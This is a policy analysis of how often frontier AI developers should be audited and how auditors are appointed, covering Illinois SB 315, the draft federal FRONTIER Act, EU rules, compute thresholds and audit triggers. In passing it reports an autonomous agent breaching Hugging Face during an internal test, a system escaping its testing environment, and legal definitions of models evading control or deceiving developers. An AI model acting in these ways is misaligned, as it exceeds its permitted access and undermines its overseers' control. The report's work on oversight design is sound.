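# How often to audit frontier AI developers, and how to keep the auditors independent

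## What a frontier AI audit is and which laws require one

In a frontier AI audit, people from outside the company examine how a developer of very capable general-purpose AI models handles the risk that those models will contribute to a disaster. US state laws and the main federal bill on the subject use "frontier" for a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Only a few companies work at that scale, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

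Illinois became the first US state to require annual frontier AI audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The requirement takes effect in 2028. A bill that Congress has not passed would create a similar requirement nationwide and a stricter one for the largest companies. California, New York and the European Union rely mainly on disclosure, incident reports and testing.

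The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The federal bill uses nearly the same definition. An audit under either text therefore does not cover biased hiring tools, privacy or copyright.

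### What the auditor examines

The auditor starts from the developer's "frontier AI framework", a document describing how the company identifies and limits catastrophic risks. SB 315 requires the framework to address ten matters. These include which capabilities the developer regards as dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it does when a test finds one. They also include security, especially the protection of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can try to remove its safeguards.

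The rest is about the organisation, such as how the company responds to an incident and whether anyone reviews the safeguards before a release. Under the Illinois act, the auditor also assesses internal controls in detail, including whether the company has named senior staff to carry out the framework and given them the power to do it. Much of the work is therefore reading records and interviewing people, which is more like auditing a bank's controls than running a laboratory experiment.

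An audit that covered only released products would miss part of the danger. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. As written, SB 315 and the federal bill both cover such cases, because they require the framework to address a company's internal use of its own models.

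### Compliance audit, adequacy assessment and model evaluation

People use "audit" loosely for three kinds of work, and an example may help separate them. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a pathogen, and to add a filter on dangerous biology questions before releasing any model that scores above 60.

A model evaluation is a test in which evaluators give a model questions or tasks and report the result, such as a score of 72. They need access to the model but not necessarily to the company's files, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether the company kept any promise.

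A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what the law or its own framework requires. The auditor would look for evidence that the test took place before the release, that the recorded score matches the raw results, and that the filter was running on release day. If the evidence shows all three, the developer passes, even if 60 was a poor choice of threshold.

An adequacy assessment judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The assessor asks whether the threshold of 60 is low enough, whether the test measures the ability that matters, and whether a determined user could get around the filter. Two competent assessors might well disagree.

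The difference matters because the developer writes the framework. A company that promises little faces an easier compliance audit than one that promises a lot, so a regime with only compliance audits mildly rewards vagueness. However, the findings of compliance audits are easier to verify and to defend in court. Adequacy assessments need a standard to measure against, and there is little agreement on one. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, similarly argued at a December 2026 panel that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The lack of agreed standards is also a problem for compliance audits,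 because SB 315 requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any that deal with frontier AI.

The federal bill does include a standard for adequacy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), known as the FRONTIER Act or H.R. 9925, defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation sufficient for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. An assessor who applies this test has to judge how much good a model will do as well as how dangerous it is, and expertise in AI safety does not obviously equip anyone to judge the benefits.

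Audits of the same kind can also differ in how much confidence they justify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest level is an audit of a particular system over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification meant to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. A yearly visit in which the auditor reads documents on the company's premises would seem to belong near the bottom, since it depends heavily on the company producing honest records. No US statute discussed here uses the scale.

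### The parties, and why the developer usually pays

The developer holds the information, and the auditor examines it. A regulator can act on the findings. In Illinois, the regulators are the Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties, and the state's emergency management agency, which collects reports. The public bears the risk if the audit fails, but it has no part in choosing the auditor and sees the report only after the developer has redacted it.

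Under both SB 315 and H.R. 9925, the developer hires the auditor. One reason is that the company whose activity creates the risk then pays for the audit, and the state does not have to employ its own specialists. Utah lawmakers are also considering mandatory audits. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative there, told the December panel that public support appears strong but that his colleagues are looking for a way to require audits without expanding government, Keith reported.

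A private contract also makes access easier to arrange. An auditor has to see trade secrets and security details, and a company will share these more readily under terms it has negotiated. The Illinois General Assembly partly addressed this concern by allowing a developer to restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read material on the premises, and impose confidentiality. The developer must still give access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit. Private contracts are also familiar, since companies have long hired the firms that audit their financial accounts.

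Fiefia himself acknowledged that a company creates a conflict of interest when it selects and pays its auditor. SB 315 and H.R. 9925 both forbid the company and the auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, or to agree on any payment that depends on the audit's results. These rules don't address the auditor's interest in being hired again the next year.

Developers can fund audits without choosing the auditors. SB 315 already requires large developers to pay the state agency a proportional share of the cost of administering the act. The legislature could have used the same levy to pay for auditors chosen by the agency, but it did not. Rep. Pramila Jayapal has made a more radical proposal to test high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before release, according to Broadband Breakfast.

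### What Illinois requires

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

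From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, such a developer must retain a third party each year to audit its compliance with the act's section on frontier AI frameworks. The audit covers somewhat more than the framework itself, because the section also requires the developer to publish a report when it releases a new model, to send the state a summary of risk from internal use every three months (or on another reasonable schedule it specifies), and not to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It is still a compliance audit, because the section requires the developer to describe its thresholds and mitigations and to follow what it has described, but sets no minimum for either.

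The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" and list any material deviations and the reasons for them. The act defines neither "substantially" nor "material", so auditors will have to use considerable judgement. It also sets no date by which the auditor must finish. The developer must retain an auditor each year, but the 30-day deadline for publication starts only when the developer receives the report. A slow audit could therefore delay publication of the first findings until well into 2029.

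The report goes to the developer first. Within those 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Officials who ask for access also get the report "with redactions." Another clause of the act passed by the Illinois General Assembly exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that the drafters expected the state to hold some. But the audit provisions don't require developers to provide them, so in practice the developer makes the first decision about what its regulator can read.

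### What the FRONTIER Act would require

H.R. 9925 contains two duties. The milder one closely follows the Illinois law. A large frontier developer, which the bill defines by revenue and by spending on AI over the preceding three years, would have to retain an independent auditor within a year of enactment and annually after that. The auditor would check only whether the developer complied with its own framework, which is a slightly narrower scope than in Illinois. The bill is less clear about who sees the full report. One clause gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, access to a redacted copy on request. Another requires a developer that redacts any publication under the same section to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. If the second clause covers audit reports, as it appears to, the federal regulator would see more than the Illinois regulator.

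The heavier duty falls on "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that holds a licence from the Commerce Department, for a continuing adequacy assessment. The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least once every six months. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives then lays down a timetable:

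1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment, with any weaknesses it has found and the corrections it recommends.
2. Within 14 days the developer writes back with what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another 7 days the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. By the thirtieth day after receiving the report, the developer files a response with the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

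The developer and the government receive the findings at the same time, which is the most important difference from the compliance audit. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model by emergency order. The Under Secretary could also demand extra assessments between the regular ones.

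The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The duty to retain an IVO would begin up to a year after the department licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. Even if the department granted that licence on the day the rules came out, about eighteen months could pass between enactment and the first engagement, and another six before the first report.

### Regimes that stop short of an audit duty

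California's SB 53 covers models above the same computing threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework, and the law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026). Neither state requires an annual independent audit. Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, set rules for auditors but don't require anyone to be audited.

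The European Union's AI Act emphasizes model evaluation. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. Providers may do this themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code companies can follow to show compliance with the Act, also calls for signatories to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions.

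The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 is a set of pledges that no court can enforce. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported that month in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development."

| Regime | Duty | Interval | Who appoints and pays | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
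|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance audit | Yearly from 2028 | Developer | Developer; then, redacted, the state agency, Attorney General and public | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Compliance audit | Yearly, starting within a year of enactment | Developer | Developer; then, redacted, federal officials, participating state attorneys general and public | $1 million per violation per day | Bill, under revision |
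| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO | At least every six months | Developer retains the IVO; no express clause on payment | Under Secretary and developer together; then, redacted, the public | $1 million per violation per day | Bill, under revision |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure and incident reports; no audit | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | None for lack of an audit | Enacted |
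| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure and incident reports; no audit | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | None for lack of an audit | Enacted; effective January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model evaluation; external evaluators under the code | Tied to the model, not the calendar | Provider | EU AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Act in force; code voluntary |
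| White House Accord | Pledge to use an outside auditor | No legal interval | No legal rule | No legal rule | None | Voluntary |

OpenAI has supported several of these arrangements in different ways. It and Anthropic took part in the negotiations over the Illinois law. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, spoke of "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress acts, according to Broadband Breakfast. In September OpenAI signed the Accord. This amounts to support for harmonised state rules and a voluntary outside auditor, but not to an endorsement of H.R. 9925 or of six-monthly adequacy assessments by a licensed body, which would bind OpenAI far more tightly than anything it has signed.

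### The FRONTIER Act from June to December 2026

The federal bill began as a much broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in early June. The draft covered subjects from workforce development to international standards, and its part on frontier models already included independent verification organizations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little against the dangers of advanced AI.

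On July 23 Obernolte introduced the narrower H.R. 9925 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. The bill replaced the three-year limit with a bar, with no expiry date, on state rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said in its summary that the clause matches preemption to the functions the federal act would take over. Fiefia's December complaint that "three years is a lifetime in AI" therefore fits the June draft better than the bill as introduced.

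The bar's effect on Illinois is uncertain. States could not "adopt or enforce" such rules, which would seem to prevent Illinois from enforcing its existing audit duty, but a lawyer for the state could argue that an obligation enacted in 2026 is not "new". Under SB 315, if the state agency designates a federal regime whose audit and incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent, a developer can satisfy the Illinois act by complying with that regime. A breach of the federal standard then counts as a violation of the Illinois act.

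Trahan has since moved away from the July text. On November 19 she published an outline of a new version that would leave state laws in force where they are more protective than the federal act, expand independent verification, and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text had not appeared. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. According to the same report, Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The bill's supporters had hoped for a hearing in November, but no news report of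 one has been found.

If H.R. 9925 does not pass in any form before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, it has to start again. Democrats will control both chambers, which makes a stricter text more likely to reach a vote. However, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Rep. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting a testing and auditing bill, also with a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast. At the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect one either. For now, Illinois has the only US law that will require frontier developers to retain an outside auditor, starting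 January 1, 2028.

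## Deciding who must be audited and what starts an audit

A legislature that wants frontier AI audits must decide which developers are subject to them and, separately, what starts an audit. SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act concentrate on the first decision, defining the covered companies in some detail. For the second, they rely mostly on a calendar schedule, regardless of what a company is building at the time.

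Coverage, written a, is the chance that a given violation falls within the scope of some audit in a year. If the rules wrongly exempt a developer, its a is zero, and neither a better auditor nor a larger fine will help. A mistake about what starts an audit is harder to notice. The developer pays for its audit and the auditor does honest work, but the audit comes months after the company began using the model.

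### Training compute

Training compute is the most common criterion for deciding which developers to cover. A developer can estimate it before a run begins. More compute has also generally produced more capable models, which is why *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, treats it as a useful proxy for capability. The US texts set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth of that, to identify models with systemic risk.

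The Illinois and federal definitions both count the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) and other major modifications. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model even though no single stage passed the threshold.

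Neither definition counts the computing used to run a model, called inference, and this gap is growing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that newer methods improve a model's capabilities after training by using more computation when the model runs. Inference compute also determines how many copies of a model a company can run at once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses inference compute, not training compute, as the input when modeling AI systems that do AI research. A company that trained its largest model with 9 × 10^25 operations could run 100,000 copies of it to do its own research without having to be audited under either definition.

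Companies that build on someone else's model are a harder case. The Illinois General Assembly provided that the original developer isn't responsible for a version modified by an unaffiliated company, and that the modifying company is a frontier developer only if it meets the definition with respect to its own version. If a start-up downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, but the start-up performed less than a fifth of that. The text does not make clear whether the start-up must also count the original developer's operations.

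Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, raises the same problem. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. That ratio may not hold for today's frontier models, but the statutory definitions do not clearly add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total, so distillation is a plausible way to stay under the compute threshold.

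A regulator would also have trouble checking a developer's FLOP count. When Epoch AI tried to list the models above 10^25 FLOP, it found that several developers had published too little for it to estimate training compute directly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that no clear common method exists for measuring FLOP across different types of systems. In practice, the developer decides whether it has crossed the threshold, unless the law requires the developer to keep compute records that an official can inspect.

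### Revenue and AI spending

Revenue is much easier to check, since companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. A revenue threshold also spares small firms. A committee analysis for the California Assembly gives this as the reason for adding a $100 million revenue test to SB 53. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators raised the figure to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

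However, revenue is a poor indicator of danger. A laboratory with no product can train a very capable model on investors' money, while a model trained by a profitable retailer may be mediocre. A developer can also keep its revenue low by delaying sales or by licensing its models through a distributor that it doesn't control.

Revenue thresholds also delay audits. Illinois uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that first passes $500 million in March 2028 does not qualify until January 2029. It then has 90 days to retain an auditor, which takes it to April. Rep. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, has a longer lag for new systems. As Broadband Breakfast describes the bill, an operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the prior year. If "system" means a particular model, a new one can't qualify in its first year, however capable it is.

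Spending on AI development is a better guide than revenue to what a company is trying to build, and it rises earlier. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, among other things, regardless of how the company treats it for tax or accounting purposes. A spending test misses developers who get good results cheaply. It can also lead to disputes over shared costs. For example, if a data centre trains models at night and serves customers by day, the company will have some freedom to decide how much of the bill is "development".

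A developer could also use its corporate structure to avoid an audit requirement. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives adds together the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates, but its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns its AI laboratory directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, as the Illinois definition covers both direct and indirect control, but a group with its revenue in one company and its AI spending in another would have good reason to argue for the literal reading in court.

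The amount of compute that a dollar threshold represents also changes over time. Lieu's bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a system needs more compute to qualify even if no one decides to raise the requirement.

### Measured capability

A capability threshold most closely matches lawmakers' concerns. A rule might cover any developer whose model can give a novice substantial help with a pathogen in a controlled test, or break into a well-defended network unaided. It would cover the developer of an efficient but dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but not the developer of a larger model with no dangerous skills.

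The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives DeepSeek as an example of what a compute threshold misses. DeepSeek's models at the time fell below 10^26, but testing by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The finding concerns weak safeguards more than strong capabilities, so a capability threshold would catch such a model only if it could also do serious harm once someone had removed the safeguards.

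The rule is hard to apply in practice because someone must test a model before anyone knows whether it is covered. The developer has the earliest access and an interest in a low score. It might allow the model few attempts at each task, or withhold software tools that a real attacker would use. Even honest testing can't begin until training has produced something to test.

The US texts avoid the problem by letting developers already covered by the law set capability thresholds in their own frameworks. The EU goes a little further. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the models the threshold was meant to catch.

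### How a compute threshold drifts

Each year, developers need less compute to reach the same level of capability, because researchers find better algorithms and prepare better data. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take 10^26 ÷ r^t FLOP t years later. If r is 3, the figure for 2028 is 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25. A developer could then match a 2026 frontier model with a ninth of the compute that SB 315 requires for coverage, in the year the Illinois audit duty begins.

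| Efficiency gain per year | Compute in 2028 to match 10^26 FLOP in 2026 | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10^22 | about 7 months |

Nobody knows which row is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on a 2024 study, puts the gain at 2 to 6 times a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times. The top of that range matches the estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Its author tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each of several capability levels, then averaged the trends using weights he described as subjective. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports direct estimates from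 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, and warns that the method is quite unreliable.

The *Epoch AI* essay on software progress found published estimates for the first stage of training that range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess, which includes later training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Threefold a year is therefore a fairly cautious assumption, and even that changes the requirement ninefold in two years.

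The lower rows of the table are less reliable than the upper ones, partly because the rates are extreme. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also presents evidence that efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field. If improvements help large runs more than small ones, a saving measured near 10^26 FLOP will be smaller for smaller runs. Some of the gain also seems to come from better data, including data generated by larger models, which a small developer may not be able to get.

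Growth in computing has the opposite effect to efficiency, making the threshold too low as more models cross it. Epoch AI's projection starts with xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, the first model in its data with an estimated training compute above 10^26. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030, with scenarios from 61 to 528. The projection counts models, not companies, and leaves out variants that share a training run. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this prospect "scope creep".

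Whether to lower or raise the threshold depends on the type of danger. The threshold should fall if a model stays dangerous even as other models improve. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen will be about as dangerous in 2028 as in 2026, and by then it will take less compute to train. There is a better case for raising the threshold if the danger depends on what everyone else has. A hacking tool that was alarming in 2026 may achieve little in 2028 against defenders who use much stronger models. Both laws use one threshold for biological weapons and cyberattacks, so no single adjustment will suit both risks.

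### The FRONTIER Act's double test and one-way thresholds

The June discussion draft of the federal bill would have covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, ArcaMax reported. The July bill replaced this with two tests, both of which a developer must meet to be covered. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. For a "very large" developer, which would need the stricter adequacy assessment, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Officials would apply the tests on the first day of each month, which would remove most of the lag in the Illinois rule.

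The double test has an odd result. A laboratory that has spent $9 billion over three years and trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, but sells nothing, falls into neither tier. If it then takes in $60 million in revenue, it must have a yearly compliance audit. If its spending reaches $15 billion and its revenue $3 billion, it still needs only the compliance audit, because its revenue is below the $5 billion threshold.

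The spending test is reasonable because it excludes large companies with minor AI projects. The revenue test is harder to justify. Revenue might be a proxy for public exposure, but the bill covers risks from internal use, which don't depend on having customers. It might also be a proxy for ability to pay, but a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an audit. If an audit cost $3 million, a figure used only for illustration, that would be 0.3% of the company's AI spending. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover companies that meet the spending test but not the revenue test, though it would also bring in some high-revenue companies with modest AI programmes. Keeping only the spending test would be simpler.

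The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but may not lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons.

There is a reasonable case for this ratchet. Developers can plan around a law whose reach will not expand without a vote in Congress, and smaller companies need not worry that an official will extend it to them. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the bill's rulemaking authority as narrow, which may have helped it win bipartisan support. Inflation will push companies over the dollar thresholds, and the growing number of models above 10^26 could overwhelm a new office. Epoch AI concludes that regulators using a compute threshold must either raise it over time or handle a large number of models.

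One objection to letting the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it is that this conflicts with the bill's other instructions. The Under Secretary must set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, considering, among other things, advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are mostly a reason to lower the compute threshold. On a plain reading, an official who raised it to 10^27 and regretted it could not even return it to 10^26. *The Closing Window*, by contrast, holds that the threshold must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than it specifies.

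The objections to the ratchet seem stronger, mainly because the company tests already protect small firms. Cutting the compute threshold to 10^25 would not subject a start-up that spends $50 million to an audit, because its spending would still be far below $1 billion. The start-up would have to file the transparency and incident reports that the bill requires of every frontier developer, but Congress could limit those requirements separately.

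A more cautious design would allow both increases and decreases but make decreases slower, perhaps with a longer notice period and a chance for Congress to object. The EU already lets the Commission amend its compute threshold as technology changes. California legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions. Instead, from 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year, which the legislature would have to enact.

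### Events that could start an audit

Under SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, events trigger reports, but the compliance audit remains annual. The licensed bodies that would assess very large developers under the federal bill could choose to report more often as risks change. At least five types of event could be used to trigger audits.

The most obvious trigger for an audit is a model's first public deployment. It has a clear date, and the developer has just finished its safety tests, so the auditor can compare what the company did with what it promised while memories are fresh. The federal definition of deployment excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation, so a developer can bring in external testers without triggering an audit.

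Rules on substantial modification are meant to stop a company from having one version checked and then releasing a very different one. The term is hard to define. The federal bill describes it as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights, that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This definition is close to circular, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write proper criteria. In Illinois, a developer describes in its own framework how it decides that a change is large enough to require new disclosures.

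Internal use matters because employees and automated agents can use a model for months before the public sees it. Illinois requires the framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but doesn't define the term. A workable definition might be based on how many copies run at once and whether they can change the company's code or reach the open internet.

The earliest trigger for an audit is the start of a large training run. An auditor can then check that the security around the weights is in place and that the company has planned its tests, but can't assess the model because it doesn't exist yet. Some runs will fail or stop early, so a full audit of each would waste money.

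The last trigger is a reported incident, which gives the auditor something specific to investigate. The developer is usually the first to report, and if every report automatically led to an extra audit, at the same assumed cost of $3 million, companies would be more reluctant to count an event as an incident. It would be better to let the regulator decide after reading the report, and to make an audit automatic only when a developer has failed to report an incident.

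The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, which shows how much this choice matters. Broadband Breakfast, citing Roll Call, reported that the test prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. The table assumes that the unreleased model had passed 10^26 FLOP and that both texts were in force.

| Event | What it starts in Illinois | What it would start under the FRONTIER Act | Would it have applied to the July breach? |
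|---|---|---|---|
| First public deployment | Transparency report | Transparency report | No; the model was unreleased |
| Substantial modification | New transparency report; the developer sets the test | New transparency report; federal criteria | No; the duty arises on deployment |
| Extensive internal use | Risk summary every three months or on another agreed schedule | Much the same | Perhaps, if an internal test counts as use |
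| Start of a large training run | Nothing by itself | Nothing by itself | Yes, before the breach, if the law had such a trigger |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | Afterwards; probably under the federal bill, doubtful in Illinois |

An audit requirement tied to deployment would not have brought auditors to OpenAI before the breach or immediately after it, because the model was still unreleased.

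The difference in the last row comes from the definitions. In the May 2026 text of SB 315, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer also counts in some circumstances, but not during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The federal bill has no injury requirement for loss of control. Rep. Houchin, who supports the federal bill, said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Trahan that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She said such an incident should not be kept secret. Lieu introduced a separate bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. His bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it appears not to cover the breach that prompted it.

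### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some of these problems come from regulating individual models. The alternative is to cover companies based on their overall AI development, then audit how they manage risk across everything they build. The simplest version would be a spending threshold with no compute test.

Most of what a compliance auditor examines concerns the company rather than a particular model. How the company protects weights, how it responds to incidents and how much authority its senior safety staff have do not change each time it trains a new model. Models are also hard to tell apart when a developer keeps retraining them and combines several in one product. A rule that applies to the company doesn't require anyone to decide whether a version is new, and it covers internal use before release. A spending threshold covers some activities that a threshold based on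 training compute misses, such as running thousands of copies of a model to do research. Spending can also be checked against financial records, which is easier than verifying a count of operations.

But a company's size is a crude measure of danger. A rule based on size would cover a large firm that spends billions on driver-assistance software and has no general-purpose model. The Carnegie Endowment explains that California combined a company test with a model test to avoid burdening both smaller companies and less capable systems. A company test alone would still burden large companies with less capable systems. *The Closing Window* raises a more serious objection. If efficiency keeps improving, developers may eventually train catastrophically dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and a small company with such a model would fall below a spending threshold. A company-wide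 audit might also become too general. The auditor could confirm that the firm has sound procedures without checking whether staff followed them for the model that posed the danger.

On balance, it seems better to audit the company, but company-level criteria alone seem a poor way to decide who needs an audit. Who must be audited is still unsettled, even in states that have already passed laws. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on implementing California's law, the state has yet to decide, among other things, which companies should be subject to it.

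### A layered rule

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* suggests that compute may be most useful as an initial measure for finding models that need a closer look. A law based on this idea could apply cheap tests to many developers and expensive ones to few. The figures below come from existing texts where possible, and nobody has shown that they are the best ones.

1. **Notice.** Any developer that starts a training run expected to pass 10^25 FLOP tells the regulator, and reports its compute, spending and revenue. Later training counts towards the total, as does compute that another company spent on the starting model. The developer also reports how much computing it uses to run its models internally.
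2. **Audit duty.** A developer above the compute filter owes a regular audit of the whole company if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years or earned more than $500 million in the past year. Either is enough.
3. **Designation.** The regulator can add a developer below these figures if government or independent tests show that its model has a defined dangerous capability. The developer can contest the result.
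4. **Depth.** The same tests decide whether a covered developer needs an adequacy assessment in addition to the compliance audit.
5. **Extra audits.** Extensive internal use of a much more capable model starts a limited audit, and so does deployment or a substantial modification if no auditor has yet examined that version. After an incident the regulator decides.
6. **Review.** The regulator reviews the thresholds every year and can move them in either direction. Any increase lapses after two years unless the regulator renews it.

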